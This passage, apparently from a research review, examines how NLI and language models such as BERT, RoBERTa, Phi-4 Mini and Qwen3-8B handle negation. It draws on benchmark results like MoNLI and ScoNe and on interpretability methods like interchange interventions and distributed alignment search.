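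They then tested pairs in which both sentences had the same invented noun and verb. When the two sentences were exact opposites, accuracy after training on about 52,000 pairs ranged from 24% to 91%, depending on the network. With about 479,000 pairs, it ranged from 74% to 86% but still varied widely between sets of invented words, with standard deviations of 12 to 18 points. So the meaning of "all" or "don't" in these networks depended partly on the words around it.

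The baseline learner would fail here too, because it has no entries for "blicket". A person would pass by noticing that the two nouns are the same, so the test is reasonable by a human standard even though it doesn't meet the formal condition. The low scores on opposites may also be due to the training data, in which Goodwin and colleagues balanced the nouns and verbs but not the logical relations.

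*SETI* (Fu and Frank, 2023) reports an experiment with six pre-trained models that comes very close to removing sentences from the "if–then" example. It combines two inferences in one sentence pair. For example, "Someone realizes that a boy is jumping into the water" entails "A kid is jumping into the water", because what people realise is true and a boy is a kid. If either inference fails, as the first does when the verb is "hopes", the pair is not an entailment. The rule for combining them is therefore "and", which has four possible inputs.

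In one setting, the models were trained only on pairs in which both inferences held or both failed, then tested on pairs in which just one held. Accuracy fell to about 50% for all six models. The training data were consistent with the rule "and", but also with copying the first inference or copying the second. A model that followed either copying rule would get half the test pairs right if the first inference held in half of them and the second in the other half. The models did well when training had included all four combinations of the two inferences holding or failing, in other kinds of sentence.

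Fu and Frank found that two examples, one for each missing input, drastically improved most of the models, as the definition would predict. But every test pair in this setting had the label "non-entailment", so the models may only have learned to give that answer more often.

Negation caused particular difficulty in a more recent experiment. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) trained small transformers to find truth values that make a logical formula true. They left one combination of symbols out of the training data at a time, then tested the models on it. The models usually succeeded, for instance when "not" had never appeared before the variable *b*. But they failed when the new combination was "not" applied to "and", "or" or "exclusive or". None of the architectures could solve even "not (*a* or *b*)" if "not"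 had never appeared before "or" in training.

Langedijk and colleagues doubt that transformers can learn a general "not" from data alone. Whether the training data were sufficient again depends on the intermediate values in the tree. If these are true and false, "not" has only two possible inputs, and the training data included both. But the models had to produce an assignment that makes the formula true, so the natural intermediate value may be the set of all such assignments. "Not" then has many possible inputs, and the training data may not have included the set for "*a* or *b*". The training data also had no labels for the intermediate values. Their success with most other combinations still suggests that "not" was harder for the models than the rest.

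### What pre-training has already shown

The baseline learner starts with empty tables, whereas BERT is pretrained on billions of words before fine-tuning. The definition doesn't specify whether that text counts as training data. If it does, a test can be fair even when the fine-tuning data leave out a necessary step, because the model may have learned that step during pretraining. But ordinary text rarely states which sentence entails which, and it doesn't label the intermediate steps. A model can therefore encounter "not" thousands of times without seeing every input and output of a function for "not".

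Pre-training can also make a model's success misleading. A combination that researchers hold out of the fine-tuning data may still have appeared in the pre-training data. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced words in tests of this kind with words that the models could not have encountered in pre-training. The scores of pre-trained models dropped drastically, while those of models without pre-training did not. Some of the pre-trained models' apparent skill at combining words therefore depended on earlier exposure to those words.

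One remedy is to fine-tune models on information that can't have been in their pre-training text. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) uses datasets built for this purpose. Invented facts are easy to isolate this way, but the word "not" is hard to isolate because any model that can read English has already seen it many times. Researchers can therefore check whether a pre-trained model's fine-tuning data are sufficient by themselves, but they can seldom prove that the model lacked the information it needed.

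## Negation that reverses entailment: failure before training, success after it

Researchers can check whether a pre-trained model has learned everything a test requires except the effect of "not", even though they can't list all it has learned. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts do this for one kind of inference, using the MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI) dataset. They tested four models before and after training them on negated sentences, then examined how BERT reached its answers.

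### Flowers and plants

"The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", because all flowers are plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction. "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers", but not the other way round, since children without flowers could still be holding ferns. In general, if *A* entails *B*, then "not *B*" entails "not *A*". Linguists call this property of negation downward monotonicity. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) notes that some quantifiers, "if" clauses and superlatives can have the same effect.

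Geiger, Richardson and Potts built MoNLI from SNLI sentences. In each sentence, they replaced one noun with a broader or narrower word from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The new word also had to occur in the SNLI training data, and the sentence had to still sound natural. Each sentence and its edited version gave two pairs, one in each direction, so one pair is an entailment and the other is neutral. Of the 2,678 pairs, 1,476 have no negation affecting the changed word, and 1,202 have a "not" that applies to it in both sentences.

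The table shows the results for models trained on SNLI, before and after the researchers retrained them on some of the negated pairs. CBOW is a simple model that ignores word order. Random guessing would score 50% on either part of MoNLI.

| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | SNLI after retraining | MoNLI with "not" after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 65.9% | 95.5% |
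| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 74.6% | 93.5% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 56.9% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

Before retraining, BERT had the best score without "not" and by far the worst with it. If adding "not" doesn't change a model's answer, the model gets a negated pair wrong whenever it gets the same pair right without "not". BERT scored 94.4% without "not", so it would then score about 6% with it, close to the actual 2.2%. ESIM should have scored about 13% but scored 39.4%, so it fit this pattern less closely. BERT's very low score is thus partly a result of how accurately it classified the relations between the words.

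The models could hardly have learned this inference from SNLI, where only 38 pairs have a negation in both sentences. MNLI has about 18,000 such pairs, roughly 4% of the dataset, but adding it to the training data changed almost nothing. Those pairs may not involve replacing a word with a broader or narrower one, so their number doesn't show that the training data were sufficient. By the formal definition of fairness, the zero-shot test was probably unfair, even though its words and sentences were familiar.

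### Retraining on negated pairs with other words

Geiger, Richardson and Potts then used inoculation, retraining the model on up to 1,002 negated pairs and testing it on the other 200. The two sets had no changed words in common, so a model that had memorised a label for each word pair would fail the test. A model could instead pass by learning to reverse the relation between any two words, because it already handled such relations correctly in sentences without "not".

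All four models scored at least 90% on the new negated pairs, but only BERT also kept its SNLI score. ESIM's fell by 31 points, to 56.9%. The retraining pairs include no contradictions, and a model that stopped answering "contradiction" would lose about a third of its correct SNLI answers. That would put ESIM at about 59%, close to its actual score. If that is what happened, the fall came from the missing label and not from negation.

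Most of the necessary word knowledge came from pre-training. When trained on the negated pairs but not on SNLI, BERT scored 96.7% on those pairs with pre-training and 62.3% without it. ESIM, which starts with pre-trained vectors for single words, scored 98.0% without SNLI and 35.5% without those vectors. The models therefore only had to learn from the negated pairs how "not" affects relations they already knew, much as BERT learned to use word order on HANS from a few hundred inverted sentences.

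The test is weaker than these scores suggest. Its 200 pairs come from only six words, apparently the broader word of each pair, and "dog" and "building" alone account for 152 of them. BERT's 90.0% would have a standard error of about two points if the pairs were independent, but pairs about dogs have much in common, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The researchers also chose which retrained version to report by its average score on the SNLI and MoNLI test sets, which makes the figures a little too high.

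A model can also exploit a pattern in the labels. In a negated pair, the hypothesis is entailed exactly when it has the narrower word, so a model can answer correctly by judging whether the hypothesis contains a narrow word like "pug" or a broad one like "dog", without checking that pugs are dogs. Pairs with unrelated words, such as "not holding plants" followed by "not holding cars", would expose this shortcut, but there are none. CBOW's 95.5% shows that the test requires little sentence structure. BERT's 62.3% without pre-training is also above chance, and Geiger, Richardson and Potts take it as a sign that the data contains some accidental clues.

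Every retraining pair contains "not", so a model could fit them all by reversing the word relation in every sentence, with or without "not". Scores on the pairs without "not" would show whether this happened, but the main results table omits them after retraining, and the appendix describes tracking accuracy on SNLI and the negated pairs. BERT's 90.5% on SNLI is indirect evidence that it had not learned to reverse the relation in every sentence, since SNLI has many entailments in which a word such as "dog" becomes "animal".

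### Irrelevant negations and double negations

ScoNe-NLI, which Tan and Blanco later used, fills part of this gap. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) rewrote each of the 1,202 negated pairs in six ways, with up to two negations that may or may not affect the changed word. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the negation does not affect "horse". In "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", two negations affect the word and cancel out.

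They tested DeBERTa and RoBERTa models already fine-tuned on large NLI datasets, before and after further fine-tuning on MoNLI.

| Negations in each sentence | DeBERTa: before → after | RoBERTa: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% → 96.2% | 96.5% → 85.4% |
| One, with no effect on the word | 86.0% → 87.5% | 97.0% → 100% |
| Two, with no effect on the word | 81.5% → 99.5% | 97.0% → 100% |
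| One that affects the word | 5.0% → 100% | 3.0% → 100% |
| One that affects the word and one that does not | 5.0% → 100% | 5.0% → 100% |
| Two that affect the word and cancel out | 91.0% → 8.9% | 96.5% → 4.5% |

Before the MoNLI training, both models scored about the same as a model that ignored negation would. Their good scores on double negations came from the same mistake as their bad scores on single ones. After the training, they mostly reversed the word relation only when a negation applied to the word, so they had learned more than to react to any "not". But RoBERTa lost 11 points on sentences without negation. She and colleagues apparently also trained on MoNLI's un-negated pairs, so their results don't show what BERT had learned from negated pairs alone.

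The new rule does not extend to double negations. MoNLI's negated pairs fit both "reverse the relation if a negation applies" and "reverse it once for each negation that applies", and the models learned something like the first. When She and colleagues added ScoNe-NLI's own training pairs, both models scored 100% in every row. By contrast, training on Hossain and colleagues' negated pairs raised accuracy on single relevant negations to only 37.0% for DeBERTa and 20.5% for RoBERTa. As in Tan and Blanco's experiments, suitable examples helped far more than general training on negation.

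Researchers can also look for such weaknesses by changing one part of an input and checking whether the answer changes. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, kept the two related words fixed and changed the sentence around them. Replacing a context that preserves the direction of entailment with one that reverses it should change the answer, but replacing it with another of the same type should not. Models with similar benchmark scores behaved very differently on these comparisons. The study also found a bias towards treating contexts as if they preserved the direction and ignoring negation.

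### A two-step algorithm for MoNLI

A model that passes MoNLI may work out the relation between the two words and then reverse it, or it may reach the same answers another way. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) cite an argument by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that systematicity is a property of a system's internal representations, so correct answers alone can't establish it. Yanaka and Yamamoto list MoNLI among the benchmarks that measured only behaviour, but the original MoNLI study also examined the retrained BERT's internal representations.

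Geiger, Richardson and Potts checked whether BERT carried out this algorithm, which solves MoNLI perfectly:

1. Find the relation between the changed words. Call it *lexrel*. It is "forward" if the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word, as "flowers" entails "plants", and "reverse" if the entailment runs the other way.
2. If the sentences contain "not", switch *lexrel* to the opposite value. Answer "entailment" if the result is "forward" and "neutral" if it is "reverse".

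BERT has 12 layers, each of which computes a new vector for every word piece. In each layer, the researchers examined the vectors for the special symbol in front of the sentences and for the two changed words. This gave them 36 places where BERT might store *lexrel*.

They first trained probes, like those of Lovering and colleagues, on these vectors. A probe could predict *lexrel* well from 34 of the 36 vectors and the final answer from 32, and it did much better than control probes trained on random labels. But these results reveal little about how BERT works, because a probe shows only that a vector contains enough information to predict a value, not that the model uses the vector for that purpose. For instance, a probe could predict the final answer from the changed words' vectors in the first layer, even though BERT still had 11 layers of computation left.

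An interchange intervention tests whether the model uses it. The researchers run the model on one input, the source, and save an internal vector. They then run the model on another input, the base, replace the vector at the same place with the saved one, and let the model finish.

Suppose the base is the pair about not holding plants and not holding flowers. Its *lexrel* is "reverse", which "not" switches to "forward", so the answer is "entailment". In a source pair where "pugs" becomes "dogs", *lexrel* is "forward". If the vector saved from that source carries *lexrel*, inserting it into the base should change BERT's answer to "neutral". A vector from a source pair where "trees" becomes "elms" should leave the answer unchanged, because its *lexrel* is "reverse", the same as the base's.

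For a base *i* and a source *j*, the algorithm therefore predicts:

- the original answer to *i*, if *lexrel*(*i*) = *lexrel*(*j*);
- the opposite answer, if *lexrel*(*i*) ≠ *lexrel*(*j*).

BERT matches the algorithm on a set of examples if this prediction is right for every *i* and *j* in the set.

### The subsets on which BERT matched

After a partial search of the 36 places, the researchers chose the most promising one, the vector for the hypothesis's changed word in layer 3. They tried every combination of base and source there, about seven million interventions in all. They then drew a graph with the examples as points and connected two examples if swapping vectors between them worked in both directions. BERT matches the algorithm on any group of examples that are all connected to one another.

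The largest groups they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, about 9% of MoNLI in total. To judge whether chance could produce them, Geiger, Richardson and Potts considered a graph of *n* examples in which each connection exists with probability 1/2. The expected number of fully connected groups of size *k* is

C(*n*, *k*) × 2^(−*k*(*k*−1)/2),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* examples. With *n* = 2,678, it is below 10⁻⁸ for groups of more than 20. The groups are therefore not random noise. However, the formula treats the connections as independent, while examples with similar words probably behave alike. The largest group contains only 13 of MoNLI's 69 narrower words, so a more realistic comparison would make it look less improbable.

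The researchers concluded that BERT "partially embeds" the algorithm. The true match could be wider, because they searched thoroughly in only one place and BERT may store *lexrel* in different places for different sentences. A partial match can also mislead, as Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, which extended this way of grouping inputs. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to compute "(*a* and *b*) or *c*", and found a place in the network that appeared to hold the final answer in about 78% of interventions. It matched mostly on inputs where "*a* and *b*" was false. The answer on those inputs was *c*, so the place may have held only *c*. Similarly, BERT could have used a simpler rule that agrees with the MoNLI algorithm on some groups of words.

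### Distributed alignment search

Replacing a whole vector is crude, since the vector may hold several kinds of information, each spread over many of its numbers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the relevant part.

They illustrate the problem with a network that computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It has two neurons,

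*h*₁ = *x*₁ cos 20° − *x*₂ sin 20°,
*h*₂ = *x*₁ sin 20° + *x*₂ cos 20°,

and answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ > 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the base's first input with the source's should make the answer true. But if one replaces only *h*₁, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer stays false. One might conclude that the network has no separate record of its first input. In fact, it does, but at an angle to the neurons. If one first rotates the pair (*h*₁, *h*₂) back by 20°, replaces the first coordinate and undoes the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer becomes true.

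In a real model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS learns it by gradient descent. The training adjusts the rotation until replacing some of the rotated coordinates changes the model's answers as the algorithm predicts, while the model's own weights stay fixed. If the columns of a matrix *B* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen directions, and *h*_b and *h*_s are the vectors for the base and the source, the new vector is

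*h* = *h*_b + *BB*ᵀ(*h*_s − *h*_b).

The model keeps the base input's values in all other directions. The success measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a BERT model that they had fine-tuned on MNLI and then on MoNLI, where it reached 100% accuracy. They looked only at the vector for the special symbol in front of the sentences. In layer 9, they found 256 directions for *lexrel* and another 256 for the presence of "not" that together matched the algorithm in 100% of interventions. Groups of individual neurons matched it in only about 50%. The 100% match is the best of three runs and comes from the data used to learn the rotation, so it is optimistic.

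Geiger and colleagues tested this apparently complete confirmation of the two-step algorithm by checking whether the *lexrel* directions were made up of simpler parts. A second rotation split them into one part that held the identity of the premise's word and another that held that of the hypothesis's word. Interventions on these parts had the predicted effect in 97% to 98% of cases. At this point, BERT had apparently stored the two words and not the relation between them. But in a network trained to judge whether pairs of objects were equal, a similar attempt to split the "equal" directions succeeded only about half the time, no better than chance.

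A model that stores two words and one that stores their relation can give the same answers on every MoNLI pair, so accuracy on MoNLI cannot distinguish them. The difference may matter for generalisation, because in the first model a later layer has to turn the words into a relation and might do so only for familiar words. The result also suggests another explanation for some of the matches in the 2020 interventions. The layer 3 vector for the hypothesis's word may have encoded mainly the word itself, so the interventions may have produced those matches by replacing one word with a similar one.

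### False matches

An intervention can succeed for reasons unrelated to how a model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when the intervention acts on a combination of two kinds of direction. One kind varies with the feature under study but has no effect on the answer. The other hardly varies on ordinary inputs but would affect the answer if it did. Replacing the combination can push the model into a state it never reaches by itself, which changes the answer as predicted.

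The search method matters too. DAS allows only rotations, which are linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some sufficiently complicated map will match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they got 100% interchange intervention accuracy from language models with random weights. A perfect match is therefore informative only if the search could have failed. When Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small random network, it could not raise the match above chance, but it did better on a random network that was very large for its task.

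Researchers who use only linear maps might miss something, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pre-trained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly.

### The Polarity Composition Hypothesis

In the study that also used negated MNLI pairs, Doan and colleagues applied DAS to Phi-4 Mini and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had been fine-tuned for the test. They gave each model one or three statements and a claim, and asked whether the claim had to be true, had to be false or was impossible to determine.

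Their Polarity Composition Hypothesis is that the models first look for a statement about the same event as the claim, then compare whether the two are affirmative or negative. Let *p*ᵢ be +1 if statement *i* is affirmative and −1 if it is negative, and let *p*_c be the same for the claim. Let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the statement and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise. If at most one statement matches, the answer depends on

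*r* = Σ *m*ᵢ *p*ᵢ *p*_c,

with +1 for "true", −1 for "false" and 0 for "unknown". "John did not visit PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA" give 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, or "false". If the claim is about PlaceB, the result is 0, whatever the polarities.

Only three of seven models of similar size scored above 85% on all the preliminary tests, and Doan and colleagues examined two of those three, so their results describe how models handle negation when they succeed. Models still often fail on other questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that models repeated their original answer to such questions in 37% to 71% of cases.

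To check that they had found the right quantity, Doan and colleagues used sources designed to distinguish it from similar ones. For example, suppose the source's statement and claim both have the opposite polarity to the base's. The source and the base then have the same answer, so copying the source's answer would leave the base's answer unchanged, but copying only the claim's polarity should reverse it. The table shows the lowest accuracy across such controls, at the best layer for each position.

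| Quantity | Phi-4 Mini: end of claim | Phi-4 Mini: before answer | Qwen3-8B: end of claim | Qwen3-8B: before answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the statement (*p*ᵢ) | 68.3% | 41.7% | 70.2% | 15.3% |
| Polarity of the claim (*p*_c) | 77.0% | 52.4% | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| Agreement of the two (*p*ᵢ*p*_c) | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Same event (*m*ᵢ) | 88.4% | 68.9% | 90.7% | 62.9% |

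Each polarity is easiest to identify at the end of the claim and hard to find just before the answer, but whether the two agree remains clear throughout. One would expect this if the models combine them and then no longer use them separately.

Agreement and event matching also work together. Doan and colleagues started from prompts in which no statement matched, so the answer was "unknown", and tried to change it to a specified answer, "true" or "false". Changing only one of the two quantities succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases, while changing both succeeded in 63% to 99%.

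However, a simpler possible explanation for the near-perfect agreement scores is that the directions could hold the answer itself, since agreement means "true" and disagreement means "false" whenever the events match. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish agreement from the answer in this setting. When they took the source from a prompt without a matching event, inserting the opposite value reversed the answer over 99% of the time, as predicted. But inserting the same value, which should have changed nothing, preserved the answer in at most 13.5% of cases. The directions therefore don't have the same meaning when the events match as when they don't.

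### From "did not" to other forms

Doan and colleagues learned the directions only from sentences with "did not", then applied them, without further training, to sentences with "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". Inserting the agreement value from a "did not" sentence into a sentence with another form worked in at least 98.3% of cases. By contrast, Sullivan's fine-tuned models often learned the effect of one negating phrase but couldn't apply it to similar ones.

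This is good evidence that different forms lead to a common internal state, but if that state is just the answer, the transfer doesn't show that the models represent all negations alike. The directions for the separate polarities give a stricter test. The direction for the claim's polarity was least accurate with "failed to", the only form without a negation word, at 59.9% for Phi-4 Mini and 66.9% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 77.0% and 88.1% for "did not". The models may therefore encode "failed to" in a partly different way, although Qwen3-8B answered 99.8% of the "failed to" questions correctly.

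The directions also transferred partly to MNLI sentences. Inserting the opposite agreement value just before the answer reversed the preference between "true" and "false" in 84.6% of cases for Phi-4 Mini and 91.4% for Qwen3-8B. Inserting it at the end of the claim did so in 62.0% and 41.4% of cases. The transfer was stronger just before the answer, where the models have most likely settled on one, so it is again hard to rule out that the directions encode the answer.

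Event matching transferred less well in one direction. Making the models treat matching events as different changed a "true" or "false" answer to "unknown" in 78% to 89% of cases, but the reverse worked in only about 65%. Doan and colleagues suggest that recognising two descriptions of the same event may be a bottleneck in natural text. Qwen3-8B's errors on the negated MNLI pairs were concentrated in certain sentences, which fits this suggestion. The interventions help to identify the weak step, which accuracy alone could not show.

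The hypothesis doesn't cover downward monotonicity, because it requires the subject, verb and object to be identical. "The three children are not holding plants" and "The three children are not holding flowers" have different objects, so the formula gives "unknown" where the correct answer is "true". To handle this pair, the formula would need a relation between the events instead of a yes-or-no match, like the relation *lexrel* gives between single words in the MoNLI algorithm.

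## Negation in models tested without fine-tuning

When a model fine-tuned on MNLI mishandles "not", the clues in its training pairs are an obvious possible cause. They are a much less likely cause when researchers skip fine-tuning and have a pre-trained model fill in a blank or answer a question. But that model hasn't been taught how to do the test, so a wrong answer may reflect a mismatch between the test and what the model learned to do in pre-training.

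### "A robin is not a ..."

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) took sentences from a 1983 psychology experiment and replaced the last word with a blank. For "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...", Ettinger compared the probabilities that BERT gave to "bird" and "tree". BERT's top guess alone would have been uninformative for the negated sentences, because so many words fit.

For all 18 subjects, such as "robin", both sizes of BERT gave the true word a higher probability than the false one when the sentence lacked "not", and a lower probability when it contained "not". The larger BERT's top predictions for what a robin is not were "robin", "bird" and "penguin".

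The 1983 experiment found something similar in people. About 400 milliseconds after someone reads a word, their brain produces an electrical response that depends on how well the word fits its context. This response indicated that "bird" was the better ending with or without "not". People's quick expectations can therefore also differ from what they would judge to be true.

Ettinger added some sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ...", with "easy" and "difficult" as the two endings. The table shows how often BERT preferred the true ending.

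| Sentences | BERT: without "not" | BERT: with "not" | Larger BERT: without "not" | Larger BERT: with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories ("A robin is ...") | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Natural ("... quitting is very ...") | 62.5% | 87.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Less natural ("Vitamins and proteins are very ...") | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

The figures in the last two rows are all multiples of one eighth, so each probably comes from only eight sentences. Still, BERT clearly did not ignore "not" in the natural sentences. Ettinger suspects that such sentences are more common in the training text.

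### Likely words and true words

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the word the writer used, whether or not that word makes the sentence true. For each blank, the loss is −log *p*(*w*), where *w* is the writer's word. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers use each word in that context.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that consist of "A robin is not a" and one more word. The word is "bird" in 30 of them, perhaps in quizzes, jokes or quoted mistakes, and "tree" in one. A model that predicted these sentences perfectly would give "bird" a probability of 0.03 and "tree" 0.001, and would get this item wrong in Ettinger's test. The numbers are plausible because people usually deny things that somebody might believe, and hardly anyone would believe that a robin is a tree.

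Ettinger put a full stop after the blank, which rules out "A robin is not a bird of prey". Left-to-right models have no access to what follows the blank, so for them "bird" may begin a true sentence.

BERT's 0% therefore shows that its predictions don't follow the truth of these sentences. It is weaker evidence that BERT can't process "not".

### A first sentence that rules out one answer

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, objected that isolated sentences don't specify the situation they describe. "Birds cannot fly", for example, is reasonable to say while looking at ostriches. In their test, a sentence before the blank rules out a particular answer regardless of the model's world knowledge. For example, "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ..." rules out "draw".

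They excluded a verb to which the model already gave a high probability, so that the verb would be a likely wrong answer. For example, the larger RoBERTa's top prediction for "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ..." was "draw". In the comparison sentences, Jessica tries to draw as often as possible, so repeating "draw" is fine.

The best model repeated the verb in about 8% of cases after a negation and 52% without one. This model was a larger RoBERTa that Gubelmann and Handschuh had trained further on 315,000 Wikipedia sentences, so the result is not quite about an unmodified model. Adding an irrelevant sentence between the two sentences ("Today is Tuesday and the Sun is shining") raised its error rate to about 30%. But when the second sentence was about Cleopatra instead of the person who disliked the activity, RoBERTa repeated the verb about 86% of the time. Nearly all the models reacted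 to negation, and Gubelmann and Handschuh concluded that the best one understood it.

*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2024) repeated part of this experiment and found that the compared sentences differed in more than the negation. For example, only the affirmative versions had "really" in the second sentence. Adding "really" to the negated versions as well raised the larger BERT's rate of repeating the forbidden verb from 3% to 74%.

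They also found that in the plainest sentences, the larger RoBERTa repeated the verb in only 44% of the affirmative cases. If a model wouldn't have repeated a verb anyway, its failure to repeat it after "doesn't like to" isn't evidence that it understood the negation.

Their own test starts only from prompts where the model repeats the verb, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ..." They then make one change and measure how often the model stops repeating it.

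| Change to the sentences | Should the repetition disappear? | BERT | Larger BERT | RoBERTa | Larger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doesn't like to" in the first | Yes | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| "isn't happy to" in the second | Yes | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| Both negations | No | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| "very happy to" in the second | No | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

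The row for "very" is the most useful control. The larger BERT reacted almost as strongly to "very" as to "isn't", so much of its apparent sensitivity to negation may be a reaction to any added word. The smaller BERT reacted more to "very" than to either negation.

Only the larger RoBERTa came close to the expected pattern, and it still gave the forbidden verb in 17% and 35% of the cases with one negation. Kletz and colleagues also tested it with a name in the second sentence instead of "she" or "he". A negation in the first sentence stopped the model from repeating the verb in 64% of cases when the name was the same person's, and in 2% to 11% when it was someone else's. This RoBERTa therefore usually connected the negation to the right person, which was unexpected given BERT's results on "A robin is not a ...".

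### Larger GPT-style models

In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested models that predict the next word, including GPT-Neo and OPT models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion. They also tested OpenAI's InstructGPT and Google's FLAN-T5, which had been further trained to follow written requests (instruction tuning).

One test asks for the next word after statements like "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ..." and counts how much weight a model gives to wrong answers such as "painkiller". If *cᵢ* is the probability of the model's *i*-th most likely word and *W* is a list of wrong answers, the error over the top *k* words is

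Σ *cᵢ* [*wᵢ* in *W*] / Σ *cᵢ*,

where the bracket is 1 if the word is on the list and 0 if not. The smallest GPT-Neo did best, and the error grew with size, to 0.083 for the largest model of that family, 0.172 for GPT-3 and 0.195 for InstructGPT. Researchers call this inverse scaling.

Some of the trend may arise because small models have learned fewer word associations. A model that doesn't associate ibuprofen with painkillers won't predict "painkiller" after either "is" or "isn't", so the missing association lowers its error. Kletz and colleagues later avoided this problem by testing only verbs that the model would repeat without the negation.

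On NLI tests, size made almost no difference among the GPT-Neo and OPT models, but instruction tuning often helped a lot. The table includes the negated pairs made by Hossain and colleagues and the 200 negated test pairs from MoNLI. The prompts for the last two columns also included a statement that the question required reasoning about negation.

| Test | Majority baseline | GPT-Neo family, 6 billion | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT, with hint | FLAN-T5, with hint |
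|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, new pairs | 78.9% | 21.1% | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% | 77.0% |
| SNLI, new pairs | 56.5% | 31.6% | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| MNLI, new pairs | 39.3% | 27.5% | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% | 35.4% |
| MoNLI, negated | 50.0% | 50.0% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

Some of the low scores look more like the result of a model always giving the same answer than of the inability to reason under negation that Truong and colleagues infer. Since 78.9% of the RTE pairs are "no entailment", a model that always answered "entailment" would score exactly 21.1%, as the 6-billion-parameter model did. A constant answer would also produce the scores of exactly 50.0% on MoNLI. Such scores show that a model isn't doing the task, but they don't show whether negation is the cause.

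InstructGPT's results on MNLI are better evidence of progress. It scores 62.5%, well above the baseline and close to the 63.9% of a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI. Its results on RTE hardly differ from the baseline. Truong and colleagues caution that nobody outside OpenAI knows what data the instruction tuning used, so the data may have included similar tasks.

MoNLI was the exception, where the hint even lowered InstructGPT's score. Truong and colleagues suggest that the model correctly reasons from "dog" to "animal" but wrongly makes the same inference after "not". If it always made this error, it would score close to zero, as the fine-tuned BERT did. Its score of 40% suggests a much less regular error. They also found in a small check that ChatGPT did well on difficult examples, and warned that their conclusions might not hold for newer models.

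*This is not a Dataset* (2023) tests models on negation before and after fine-tuning. It introduces roughly 400,000 true or false sentences about common knowledge, some two thirds of which contain a negation. Without fine-tuning, large open models of the time classified the affirmative sentences well but struggled with the negative ones, and often relied on superficial cues. Fine-tuning on negative sentences improved their scores, but, as with BERT and the CheckList tests, they still generalised poorly to negation outside the training material.

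### Word overlap in a prompt

Prompted models differ greatly on HANS-style pairs. Yuan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 made few of the errors that were common in Llama 2. To study how this ability develops during pre-training, Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama-style models from scratch on two trillion tokens and tested them along the way with four worked examples in the prompt.

The model with 8 billion parameters never scored above chance on HANS. It was also at chance on SNLI and MNLI, so it had not learned the task, and its HANS score does not show whether it relies on word overlap. The released Llama 3.1 model of the same size did better, which suggests that small models learn the task late in pre-training.

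The choice of worked examples also matters. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) describes a test in which the prompt contains eight MNLI pairs, followed by a pair from HANS. This is the prompted equivalent of zero-shot transfer, and it has the same weakness because counterexamples to the overlap shortcut are rare in MNLI. The chance that eight random pairs include even one is at most about 1.5%.

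The same work cites an earlier finding that GPT-3 and RoBERTa performed similarly on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI, so greater size alone didn't remove the shortcut. All these results date from 2023 and 2024, and they don't show how current models would do on such pairs.

### Repeating the answer to a negated question

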